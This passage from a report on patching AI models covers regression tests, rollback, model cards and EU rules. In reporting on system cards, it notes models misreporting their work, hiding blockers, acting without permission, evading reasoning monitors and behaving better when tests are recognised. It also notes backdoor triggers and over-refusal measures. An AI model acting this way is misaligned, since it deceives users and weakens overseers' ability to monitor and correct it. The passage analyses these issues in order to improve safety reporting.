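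The strongest evidence on blocking launches comes from September 2026, when OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), the model was less lazy than its predecessor but not always honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

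These gains and losses may have had the same cause, because a model that learns not to give up at an obstacle may also learn not to stop and ask. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within the scope of a task and avoiding laziness. If there is such a trade-off, a second patch that restored the caution could bring back some of the laziness. Pearl gives no test scores, so it is unclear how far short the model fell. It is also unclear whether OpenAI would now stop a release just because testers felt uneasy, since in this case it had identified specific faults.

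### Combining the old and new versions

A provider that doesn't want to choose between two versions can combine their answers. A study by You and colleagues, which compared the 16 repair methods for image classifiers, also tried five ways of doing this. Soft voting averages the probabilities that the two models give to each label. Hard voting takes the most common label, but two models that disagree are tied, so in practice the more confident model's label is used. The other three methods first estimate how far to trust each model. One adds noise to the image, one switches off random parts of the network, and one uses labelled examples to make the two models' confidence comparable.

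The team tried the five methods on one repaired model from each of its five datasets. It reports similar trends for all five models but presents only one case, a face classifier repaired with Apricot. That repair had caused negative flips on 1.9 percent of all images and raised the attack success rate by about 7 percent. Combining the versions reduced both problems and kept accuracy fairly high. It also further improved the fairness measure, which the repair had already improved by 31 percent.

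The old model can also bring back the original fault, as it can when a provider sends it only risky items. In an invented case, the baseline gives a child's broken elbow a 10 percent chance of being a fracture, and the patched model gives it 70 percent. Soft voting averages these to 40 percent and misses the fracture. Hard voting misses it too, because the baseline is 90 percent sure that nothing is broken. Both models also have to process every image, which roughly doubles the computation. As You and colleagues point out, combining models reduces the effects of a bad repair without fixing its cause.

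### Training the new version to agree with the old one

A compatibility adapter gets some of the same benefit from a single model. Echterhoff and colleagues proposed it in 2024 for language models fine-tuned to particular tasks. They start with the new model's adapter and train it further on the same task. For each token in the training text, the program checks whether the adapted model predicts it correctly. If it does, training pulls the model's probabilities towards those of the new version. If it doesn't, training pulls them towards the old version's:

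loss = average over tokens of [ m × D(old) + (1 − m) × D(new) ]

Here m is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and D measures how far the adapted model's probabilities are from those of the version in brackets. The table shows negative flips as a share of all items.

| Update and test | Accuracy without compatibility training | Accuracy with it | Negative flips without it | Negative flips with it |
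|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2, sentence completion | 72.9% | 79.5% | 10.3% | 6.1% |
| Llama 1 to 2, practical common sense | 74.8% | 79.3% | 11.6% | 7.6% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, sentence completion | 78.0% | 77.9% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5, school maths | 30.0% | 27.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The method worked best when the old and new models were about equally accurate, and it could do harm when the old model was much worse. Phi 1 got only 3 percent of the maths problems right, so it provided little useful information. Most weight patches barely change accuracy, so the method should suit them, although this study did not test it on a patch.

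However, a provider would have to change the training method to use only the patched model as a guide on examples of the original fault. Otherwise, when the adapted model gets one of these examples wrong, the rule pulls it towards the old version, which has the fault. Echterhoff and colleagues also warn that the old model could pass on its biases, though they did not test this. Resistance to attack has to be protected separately, for example with the robustness-congruent training described earlier.

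### Accepting a repair only after a check

Another approach is to check each small edit before keeping it. *FORGE* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this to stop language models from writing toxic text about people of particular genders and sexes. The program has the model complete a prompt and scores the text as it grows, until its toxicity passes 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It removes each of the last five tokens in turn to find the one that adds most to the toxicity. It then tries the model's 30 most likely tokens in that place, sorts them into toxic and acceptable, and edits the weights so that the model is more likely to choose an acceptable one.

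The model then completes the prompt again. If the toxicity of the whole text has risen by more than 0.02, the program restores the previous weights. Otherwise it keeps the edit and looks for the next problem.

The team tested two editing methods on five models with up to about 3 billion parameters, using 1,886 prompts not used in the repair. Toxicity fell by 71 to 94 percent, and the differences in toxicity between groups fell by 70 to 99.5 percent. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 0.1 to 20 percent. Full fine-tuning on the same few dozen examples wrecked the models, raising perplexity by at least 400 percent. A gentler version that stopped early did less damage to GPT-2 but still raised perplexity by 23 percent.

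The check probably contributed little to these results. For GPT-2, the only model with reported counts, the program tried 17 edits and rejected one. The check also allows small increases in toxicity to add up. With up to 15 edits per prompt, each adding as much as 0.02, toxicity could in theory rise by 0.3. The fairness result is partly a by-product of lower toxicity. With one method, GPT-2's toxicity fell by 71 percent and the differences between groups fell by 72 percent, so those differences stayed about the same relative to average toxicity.

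The guarantee covers only the prompts the program repaired, and the check measures only their toxicity. An edit could pass the check and still reduce accuracy or make jailbreaks easier. A provider could add a regression suite to the check, but would then need to keep separate questions for the final re-test.

### Fixing the model while it runs

*AtPatch* (Weng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) leaves the weights unchanged and corrects some of the model's internal numbers as it processes each input. The method is for transformers, the networks behind most language models, which use a mechanism called attention to set how much each part of the input counts. In a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted by an attacker during training can attract far too much attention, as can a person's race or age in an unfair model.

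AtPatch trains a small detector to recognise this pattern. When the detector finds it, AtPatch replaces the excessive attention with the average from normal inputs and rescales the rest. Otherwise, the model runs unchanged.

In nine tests on image classifiers with backdoors, the average attack success rate fell from 98.8 to 0.5 percent, while accuracy fell by less than 0.1 percentage points. In seven tests on records about people, the share of decisions that changed when only a protected characteristic changed fell from 9.9 to 0.04 percent. Error rates may still differ between groups, because a model that does not use race can still use a postcode correlated with it.

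The detector wrongly flagged 2 to 10 percent of normal attention patterns in six of the harder tests. The method also adds 0.1 milliseconds per input if the detector finds nothing and 0.8 if it finds a problem, compared with an original processing time of 0.5 milliseconds. Both delays are tiny, but these were small models, so the delays for a large language model are unknown. Weng and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks, so the 0.5 percent may be a poor measure of resistance to a determined attacker.

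A run-time fix like this is easy to switch off, which makes it attractive while a provider prepares a weight patch. But the detector learned from one set of weights, so a later patch can make it unreliable. Like a combined model, a compatibility adapter or a FORGE repair, the run-time fix creates a new version of the product that needs its own re-test.

### Staged release, monitoring and rollback

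In a staged release, the provider gives the new version to a small share of users and increases the share in steps. The size of each step affects what the provider can detect. Suppose a patch causes a serious failure in one conversation in 10,000, and users have a million conversations a day. A release to 1 percent of users covers 10,000 conversations a day, so the chance of at least one failure is 63 percent after one day and 95 percent after three. The provider still has to recognise the failure.

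A slower release might not have exposed the problem with GPT-4o, because the small user trial had looked good. Monitoring has to include signs other than user satisfaction, such as complaints, corrections and known kinds of fault that reviewers find in a random sample of conversations. The provider should compare users of the new version with users of the old one over the same days, since behaviour also changes with weekends and news. In the X-ray example, the provider would track missed fractures in patients over 80 separately, even after a second patch had passed.

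Before the release, the team should decide which results will trigger a rollback and who can order one, including outside working hours. It also needs to keep the old version ready to run and practise switching back. The old weights may not have been tested with the current system prompt or tools, so a short regression test is worth running before the switch. A rollback also brings back the original fault, so users may again need a warning or a workaround. Changing the system prompt is faster and can help in the meantime, as it did with GPT-4o, but OpenAI notes that such changes have a more limited effect than further training.

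Once people have downloaded the weights, the provider can't change or withdraw their copies. It can still delete the file from its site, publish a warning and offer a corrected version. Some users will have compressed or fine-tuned the model, and their versions may have the same fault but a different model name. The provider also can't see how people use these copies, so it may never learn that something went wrong.

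A provider of downloadable weights should therefore demand stronger evidence before release. It can first run the patched model on its own servers, or give it to a few testers who agree not to share it, and publish the weights only after that trial. Keeping the old version available is also risky, because people will continue to download a model with the original fault. If the X-ray model were downloadable, the provider could recommend the old version for patients over 80, but each hospital would decide whether to follow that advice.

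## Recording the results in the model card

In the X-ray example, hospitals can keep the old version for patients over 80 only if somebody tells them that the patched version misses more of those patients' fractures. Developers usually report this in the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the format as a one- or two-page record to accompany every released model, because documentation at the time contained very little about how well a model worked or for whom.

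"Model Cards for Model Reporting" divides a model card into nine parts: basic details, intended use, factors that could affect performance, metrics, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations and caveats. For a patched model, the most important items are the version, the date and the results by group. The provider states under "model version" which version this is and how it differs from earlier ones, so that users can tell whether they have the latest one and match known bugs to the right version. The results should cover each group separately and combinations of groups, with confidence intervals when possible.

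The case for including combinations of groups comes from a failed lawsuit against General Motors in 1976. The judges reasoned that the company employed many women and many Black people, so it could not have discriminated against Black women. But it had hired white women as secretaries and Black men for its factories. Reporting each group separately can hide harm from a patch in the same way. If the patch harms older women but helps younger women and older men, the figures for women and for older people may hardly change.

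One of the two sample cards in the proposal compares versions of a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. Version 1 did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". The developers worked on the problem, and by version 5 the classifier's performance was much more even. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that a provider should update the card with every release. They acknowledged that their test sentences, which they built from templates, covered only a narrow range of comments, so the improvement on real comments may have been smaller.

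### What the entry for a patched model needs

The original list assumes a new model. After a patch, readers mainly want to know what is different and which of the old test results still apply. The entry therefore needs:

- exact identifiers for both versions, which for downloadable weights means a hash of every file, including any adapter
- the reason for the patch
- what changed, including any new prompt, filter, setting or decision threshold in the same release
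- the tests the provider ran, with their settings, and the relevant ones it didn't run
- results for both versions on the same items, with the number of items, the flips in each direction and an interval
- every known regression and the people it affects
- who did the testing, when, and whether they also worked on the patch
- older results that nobody has repeated, each with the version it came from

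Providers can easily get the last item wrong, because the simplest way to write a new card is to edit a copy of the old one, and any old result left in the copy then appears to describe the patched model. Deleting old results isn't ideal either, since they are still some evidence about a closely related model. With a label such as "measured on version 3.1, not repeated", readers can decide how much weight to give the result.

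The list of tests not run matters for a similar reason. If a card for an image classifier doesn't mention skin colour, a reader may assume that the provider checked it and found no problem. Mitchell and colleagues' other sample card, for a model that detects smiles, reports results by age and sex and states that the test did not cover race or skin type.

### A filled-in specimen

This is how the X-ray provider might document its restricted release. All the names and numbers are invented.

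| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Fracture reader 3.2.1, weights file 7c1e…90d4 |
| Replaces | 3.2.0, weights file b83a…12f7 |
| Release date | 14 May 2026 |
| Reason for the patch | 3.2.0 missed 30 percent of one kind of elbow fracture in children |
| What changed | Fine-tuning of all weights on 4,000 more X-rays. Same software, settings and alert threshold |
| Intended use | Patients aged 80 or under. Keep 3.2.0 for older patients and for X-rays without an age |
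| Known regression | Misses more fractures in patients over 80, mainly in women |
| Testers | The provider's test team, which had no part in the patch, 2–9 May 2026. No outside test |
| Not tested | Portable X-ray machines; children under 2 (only 11 fractures available) |
| Older results, not repeated | Accuracy by make of X-ray machine, measured on 3.1.0 in 2025 |

| Measure | Items | 3.2.0 | 3.2.1 | Items that got worse / better | Change in points (95% interval) |
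|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elbow fractures missed, children | 200 | 30.0% | 5.0% | 2 / 52 | −25.0 (−31.3 to −18.7) |
| Overall accuracy | 10,000 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 160 / 180 | +0.2 (−0.2 to +0.6) |
| Fractures missed, women over 80 | 700 | 6.0% | 11.0% | 43 / 8 | +5.0 (+3.0 to +7.0) |
| Fractures missed, men over 80 | 300 | 6.0% | 7.7% | 12 / 7 | +1.7 (−1.2 to +4.5) |
| Success of newly devised attacks | 500 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20 / 20 | 0.0 (−2.5 to +2.5) |

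The release decision used a single figure for everyone over 80, whose rate of missed fractures rose from 6 to 10 percent. The breakdown by sex shows that most of the additional missed fractures were in women. For men, the interval runs from a small improvement to a rise of 4.5 points, which is too wide to justify using the patched model for them. The table gives the numbers of items and flips, so a hospital's statistician can recalculate every interval.

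### How Google documents changes to Gemini

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes a model that Google built on Gemini 3 Pro. That was a bigger change than most patches, but the card serves the same purpose as a patched model's card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the web version of the card, makes the benchmark results easy to compare by giving both models' scores on 19 measures. Seventeen scores were higher for Gemini 3.1 Pro, one was the same, and the score on MMMU-Pro, a test of questions that involve images, fell from 81.0 to 80.5 percent.

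The safety results are much harder to interpret. Google gives only the change from the older model, with improvements in green and regressions in red. A reader who can't distinguish the colours, or a program that extracts only the text, may well take "−0.33%" for image safety as a loss, since Google describes the figures as increases or decreases "in performance". It was probably a gain. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a card from August, has the same five tests and states for each whether a higher or lower figure is better. In the February card, Google also added the remark "non-egregious" only to the increases for text and multilingual safety, which suggests that these were the regressions.

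The table shows both sets of changes in percentage points, with the directions from the August card.

| Test | Better if | 3.1 Pro against 3 Pro | 3.7 Flash against 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text safety | Lower | +0.10 | +1.17 |
| Multilingual safety | Lower | +0.11 | −0.48 |
| Image safety | Lower | −0.33 | No change |
| Tone of refusals | Higher | +0.02 | −0.47 |
| Unjustified refusals | Lower | −0.08 | +0.84 |

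The labels make the August card clearer, but its summary is generous, since three of the five measures got worse. Google DeepMind writes that the new model "performs similarly" to the old one, with low unjustified refusals. That may be a fair description of small changes, but readers can't tell because neither card gives the number of prompts or the underlying rates. An increase of 1.17 points matters much more if the old rate was 1 percent than if it was 30 percent.

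The missing sample sizes are a bigger problem for the February figures. If 2 percent of answers had flipped between the two models, Google would have needed about 157,000 prompts for an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of 0.1 points, and about 1,150 for a change of 1.17 points. Unless its tests were very large, the smaller changes could easily be due to chance, and the second decimal place means little. Google says it expects the automated results to vary, so people check the answers that the program flags. They found that the losses were overwhelmingly either false alarms or not egregious. That finding is more informative than the percentages, but it would be more useful with a count of the answers they read.

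Google also warns that it has improved its tests, so the figures aren't comparable with those in earlier cards. The improvements are presumably worthwhile, but they mean nobody outside the company can add up the changes over several releases to see whether safety has drifted. Testing one fixed older model alongside each new one, and reporting its score in every card, would solve this.

For much of the rest, Google refers readers of the February card to the Gemini 3 Pro card. It does this in ten entries, including those on training data, known limitations, safety policies, and risks and mitigations. The chain of references is longer for the Flash models. The 3.7 card lists a few limitations and refers readers to the 3.6 card for more, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* refers them to the 3.5 card. Google DeepMind (2026) relies on the 3.5 card even for the limitations of a robotics model,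 Gemini Robotics-ER 2, and lists none specific to robots in that entry. Google does not say in any of these references whether anyone checked that the old limitations still apply and that there are no new ones.

A reference to an older card can also change in meaning if that card is updated. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) notes that Google may update its cards, so a limitation added there would also become a limitation of Gemini 3.1 Pro, without notice. Copying text from older cards can also introduce errors. In the February card, the heading of the safety table gives Gemini 3.0 Pro as the comparison, but a footnote about tone gives Gemini 2.5 Pro. The August card has the same kind of mismatch, between Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash. These are probably leftovers from earlier cards, and they make it unclear which baseline Google used for the footnoted row.

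### How OpenAI documents updates

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI replaced the default models in ChatGPT and published a system card for the update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). The new models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, had the same names as two slightly older models still used in Codex, the company's programming assistant. OpenAI distinguishes them in the card by month, July or August. Without the month, a developer reading about "GPT-5.6 Sol" could be reading about a different model from the one in their software.

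Its main safety tables show the new models next to as many as four earlier ones, with fresh scores for the latest version of each. They also show why the choice of baseline matters. In one test, a program plays a user in distress through a long conversation, and OpenAI measures the share of the model's messages that comply with its safety rules. On self-harm the results were:

| GPT-5.5 Instant, original | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
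|---|---|---|---|
| 83.9% | 85.2% | 96.7% | 90.1% |

The new model did better than the May version but worse than the June version it replaced, with the share of messages that broke the rules tripling from 3.3 to 9.9 percent. OpenAI used the June version as its baseline and reported a statistically significant regression. It also said that it had seen no increase in bad answers in trials with real users and would investigate the difference. The test used deliberately hard conversations, so 9.9 percent is not the rate in ordinary use. However, user trials can miss faults, as happened with GPT-4o.

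OpenAI also reported significant drops in Sol's scores for gore and sexual content. It said it had added a safeguard outside the model to keep graphic sexual text from reaching users. Because OpenAI ran these tests with such safeguards off, readers can see that the model itself got worse and that a filter is now compensating.

The table on prompt injection also has no column for the June version or for Luna, although the text below it describes Luna as on a par with earlier models. The health results leave out the May and June versions, so they show improvement over the original GPT-5.5 Instant but not whether there was any improvement over the model that users had the day before.

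The card doesn't give sample sizes for these safety tests, and one result suggests that some were small. On requests from teenagers about dangerous challenges and age-restricted goods, Sol scored 86.5 percent and the June version scored 72.5 percent, but OpenAI found no statistically significant difference. In an ordinary unpaired comparison, the difference between those scores becomes significant with about 62 independent prompts per model. The test may have used fewer prompts than that, or OpenAI may have applied a stricter standard to allow for many comparisons. If the test was that small, it could also have missed a serious regression.

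When an update changes several models, the model card needs separate results for each, as in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2. The version that reasons before answering scored at least as well as its predecessor in all eleven categories of unsafe content. The instant version scored lower than its predecessor in five of them, which an average over both versions would have hidden. Its score for hate, for example, fell from 0.897 to 0.802.

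When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it again published regressions along with improvements. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. They took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex greatly reduce these omissions. Developers who use the models in other software have to write similar instructions themselves, so they need to know about the regression. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a change log and a separate page for a test called "Blocker Deception".

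Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also quotes the system card's findings that Astra showed more signs of knowing it was in a test and, in some tests, was better at evading programs that monitor its reasoning. The first finding weakens the claim that alignment scores stayed about the same, since a model may behave better when it recognises a test. By publishing both results, OpenAI gave readers a reason to doubt one of its own reassuring figures. OpenAI had also disclosed a decline in the previous model, writing in the system card for GPT-6 Astra that its "monitorability" had decreased compared with GPT-5.6 Sol.

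A model card has to identify the exact variant that was tested, as an outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received early access on 26 October and tested several variants with the same underlying model but different safeguards (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). An early variant without the outer filters rarely refused one set of dangerous requests, unlike earlier models tested in the same way. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused them all. Variants with the full safeguards had refused throughout. Within the same fortnight, whether GPT-6.2 Astra refused these requests depended on the variant, so a card that named only the model would not have shown which result applied.

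### Cards for downloadable weights

When a model runs on the provider's computers, the provider can correct an out-of-date card in the place where people look for it. But people who download weights may never return to the card's page. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, a card on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, covers a model that anyone can use and modify under an Apache 2.0 licence. The card's commands for downloading and starting the model refer to it as "google/gemma-4-31B".

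The name in the sample command identifies a folder, not a particular version of the files in it. If Google put patched weights in the folder, the same command would fetch the new weights, while earlier users would still have the old ones. Two people could then follow the same instructions and consult the same card but run different models. Hugging Face gives every revision of a folder its own identifier, which a user can add to the command. A provider that patches downloadable weights should print this identifier in the card, along with the hashes, and use it in the sample commands.

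Giving the patched model a new name and page is simpler, as DeepSeek did with V3.1-Terminus. The old page should then link prominently to the new one, because search results and other people's instructions will still lead to the old page. The V3.1-Terminus card has a table of old and new scores that includes the three that fell, which makes it more informative about regressions than many cards from larger companies.

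### Late, missing and out-of-date cards

In late March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought this broke promises the company had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, about three weeks after the release. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance specialist, told Fortune that the card's lateness and missing safety results suggested Google had released the model before it finished testing. Alternatively, he said, Google might publish such results only when a model was available to all its users. Google called the model a "preview", but people could already use it.

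Google also announced in the card that it would publish a detailed technical report once per model family. Patches would usually fall between reports, so the latest report might not describe the version in use. The card's 9 May update, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, usefully names the exact versions behind the scores, one from 25 March and one from 6 May.

OpenAI has also sometimes published safety results late. It updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 but did not publish the addendum with the safety results until 27 October. For those 24 days, the latest card described a model that ChatGPT no longer used by default. The update was meant to improve answers to people in distress, so doctors and parents might have wanted the results on the first day.

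Even a card published on time can contain mistakes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, opens with a change log. On 2 September 2025 the company corrected wrong figures for a test in which Claude faces impossible programming tasks. It had already printed the right figures on 5 August in the addendum for the next model, so its two documents gave different figures for four weeks. Anyone who used the old figures can learn of the error from the log. The log even records that the company replaced a semicolon with a comma, which suggests that it wasn't selecting which changes to admit.

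Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index page shows one date for each card, labelled "published or updated". For Gemini 2.5 Pro it is 27 June 2025, so a reader of the index alone would not learn of the earlier versions from April and May. Keeping the old versions online, with the date and reason for each change, would take little work.

These cases all come from large companies that publish unusually long documents. They show that even these companies' cards can be late or wrong, but not how often this happens with the many thousands of models that smaller developers share.

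### Whether to publish regressions

Publishing a regression helps the people who can do something about it. A hospital can send some patients' X-rays to the old version, and a developer can add an instruction or delay the upgrade. If the provider stays silent, each customer has to find the fault separately, and many will find it when it harms their users. Critics object that publication may help attackers, spoil the tests, cost too much or embarrass the provider.

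The worry about attackers is reasonable when they could exploit a weakness immediately. SecureBio's work suggests a way to handle it. SecureBio reported the missing refusals privately, OpenAI supplied an updated variant before the public release, and SecureBio published its findings on 2 December, about two weeks after that release. SecureBio described the kind of request that got through, which is enough for a reader to judge the problem. A model card can likewise give the category and size of a regression without the prompts that cause it.

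Secrecy works less well for downloadable weights, because attackers can compare the two versions. But publishing the details can also help attackers target people who haven't yet installed the patch. The provider should release the corrected weights first, warn known users, and then publish the details after a short, fixed delay. Most regressions need no delay, because knowing about them doesn't help an attacker. An example is a model that misses more fractures in elderly women after a patch.

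Publishing test questions, unlike publishing scores, makes it easier for developers to train on the questions, on purpose or by accident. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI gives results by category for tests based on difficult ChatGPT conversations, without printing the conversations. Outsiders can't repeat a test when its data is private, so Mitchell and colleagues wanted cards to include some public test data. A provider can use both public and private data, and give an outside organisation access to the private data.

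The re-test takes more work than recording the results, and a provider that has done one already has the figures. OpenAI now writes separate documents even for frequent updates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) appeared on 7 October with results on jailbreaks, hallucinations, mental health and other topics, and the list at OpenAI's *Deployment safety* includes an addendum for another Luna update on 29 October. A small company can't produce documents of that length every three weeks, but it could fill in a page like the specimen. The larger burden may fall on readers, who have to work out which of several documents applies to the model they are using.

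Embarrassment is probably the hardest objection to overcome, since a provider that lists its regressions can look worse than a rival that omits them. Documentation in general does bring some commercial reward. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, reported that cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. Whether admitting faults attracts or deters users is a separate question. Customers can change the incentive by asking every supplier for the same table and following up when the "known regressions" field is empty. A re-test can find no losses, but after a patch to a large model, that result may mean the provider didn't test thoroughly.

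### Machine-readable and signed records

A machine-readable card stores its contents in named fields, so that a program can find the version or the test results without interpreting prose. *Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting* (Fang and Miao, 2020) presents software that Google released in 2020 for producing structured cards. With suitable fields, a customer's software could compare the cards for two versions, list every measure that got worse by more than the customer's own margin, and flag any tests dropped from the new card.

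The fields have to be specific enough for a program to compare entries. AllenNLP's *model card*, a format for language-processing models, has a field for the version "and how it differs from previous versions", wording copied from the original proposal. But the field accepts any text, so one developer can write "2.1, fixes dates" and another can describe three regressions. A number alone isn't enough either, as the Gemini tables show. Each result needs the test's name and version, the number of items, the unit, the interval and whether higher or lower is better.

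A digital signature makes changes to a model card detectable. The provider hashes the card and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed this exact card. If the card also contains a hash of the weights, users can compare it with the hash of the file they downloaded. A mismatch shows that the card belongs to different weights, for example because someone reused the old card for a patched model or compressed the model after the provider tested it.

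The signature proves where the record came from, not that its contents are right. If Anthropic had signed its original card for Claude 4, the signature would have been valid, but the figures for the impossible tasks would still have been wrong. A provider can also sign results from a tiny test, or omit the regressions and sign the rest. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged from the start that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of the people who create it, and they also recommended outside audits and adversarial testing. An outside tester can sign its own results, so that readers know the provider hasn't altered them.

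Signatures are also less useful for a model that runs on the provider's servers. The customer can check the card but not the weights, so they have to trust that the provider is running the version the card describes.

Hashes can show when a published card has changed. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' documents, stores dated copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 card page with a hash for each. The hashes for 2 and 5 September 2026 are completely different, but OpenAI had only replaced some links. A person, or a program that compares the text, still has to check whether a change matters.

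## What laws and standards require after a model is changed

Most of the testing and record-keeping described so far is voluntary. Several laws require parts of it after a model changes, but they have different triggers, and some were not yet in force in December 2026.

| Rules | What triggers a duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |
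| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | For the original provider, a change that makes its documents out of date; for other companies, a significant change to the model | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Release of a "substantially modified" frontier model | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US rules for medical devices | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the regulator approved it in advance | In force |
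| NIST, ISO and UK guidance | Varies | Voluntary |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and some AI that is a regulated product or a safety part of one, as with many medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most Annex III uses, providers do this themselves, without an outside body, according to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 43*.

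These duties were due to start in August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, lists one standard as published, on quality management, and the rest as still in development.

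Once the duties apply, a "substantial modification" will require a new conformity assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper from a series that had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, sets out the definition. A change qualifies if it comes after the system is on the market, the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose.

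Recital 128, one of the explanatory notes that introduce the Act, is broader and refers to any change that "may affect the compliance" of a system. The difference matters because almost any weight patch may make a model less accurate for somebody. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties, so the narrower definition should count for more.

CERRE gives retraining that affects accuracy for different subgroups as an example of a change that could affect compliance. But it considers it unclear whether the same is true when an employer retrains a recruitment system on the latest twelve months of applications and performance shifts slightly between groups. It asks the Commission for criteria, examples of changes that do and do not meet them and, where feasible, numerical thresholds. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines in June 2026.

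Providers can avoid some new assessments by planning ahead. Article 43 exempts changes to systems that keep learning after release, if the provider determined those changes in advance and documented them. The definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes that the provider foresaw in the first assessment.

A planned change to one model can still cause problems in others that use its output. In an example from CERRE, a hospital uses one model to estimate the risk of surgery and passes its scores to two others, which advise on anaesthesia and warn when a patient is getting worse. The first model's provider recalibrates it under a declared plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The update probably isn't a substantial modification. But the other two models were built around the old scores, so the warning system may perform worse although nobody has changed it.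 The hospital would have to re-test all three together to find out.

Because small updates can add up, CERRE suggests that the Commission consider periodic reassessments, while noting the extra burden on providers.

For systems already on the market when the duties begin, the Act will apply only after "significant changes in their designs", although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A recital in the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. A provider with an older system could therefore delay a useful patch to avoid the full set of duties.

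The Act may also complicate a staged release. It exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE points out that trying an updated version on some users of an existing product could count as either development or deployment. If it counts as deployment, a provider that sends 1 percent of users to a patched high-risk system may already need the new assessment. A separate legal route allows real-world tests under conditions that include a testing plan and participants' informed consent.

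### What the EU tests cover and who sees the results

A new assessment under the Act covers the same requirements as the first, with no special list of tests for patched models. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, including measures against inputs designed to make the model fail. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Article 9 requires them to test against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand, much like a non-inferiority margin, but the Act lets them choose the numbers.

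The EU's general guide to product rules lets a manufacturer skip tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. With a weight patch, the provider usually has to test an aspect to learn whether the patch affected it, so the exemption shouldn't reduce testing much, though it may reduce some paperwork.

Testing for bias may require data on people's ethnicity, health or religion, which EU law protects closely. Since July 2026, the amended Act has let providers use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The permission also covers providers of AI that is not high-risk and companies that use AI made by others. It could help a tester who has too few cases from a small group, as long as the data exist.

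The test results go mainly to regulators. The technical documentation must include dated and signed test reports and a description of changes during the system's life. The provider keeps it for ten years and shows it to the authorities and any outside assessor. Customers get instructions for use, which must state the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. For most uses in Annex III, the public gets an entry in an EU database with few details of the tests. If a patched X-ray model misses more fractures in patients over 80, the hospital should learn this, but a patient might not find out.

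### General-purpose models in the EU

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and include most large language models. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The original provider has to keep the model's documentation up to date. The transparency chapter of the Commission's code of practice (European Commission, 2025) repeats this as a commitment. Under the code, providers also keep earlier versions for ten years. They give the information to companies that build on the model, and to regulators on request, but do not have to publish it.

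A patch by the original provider, however large, is legally part of the same model's lifecycle and does not create a new model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's guidelines.

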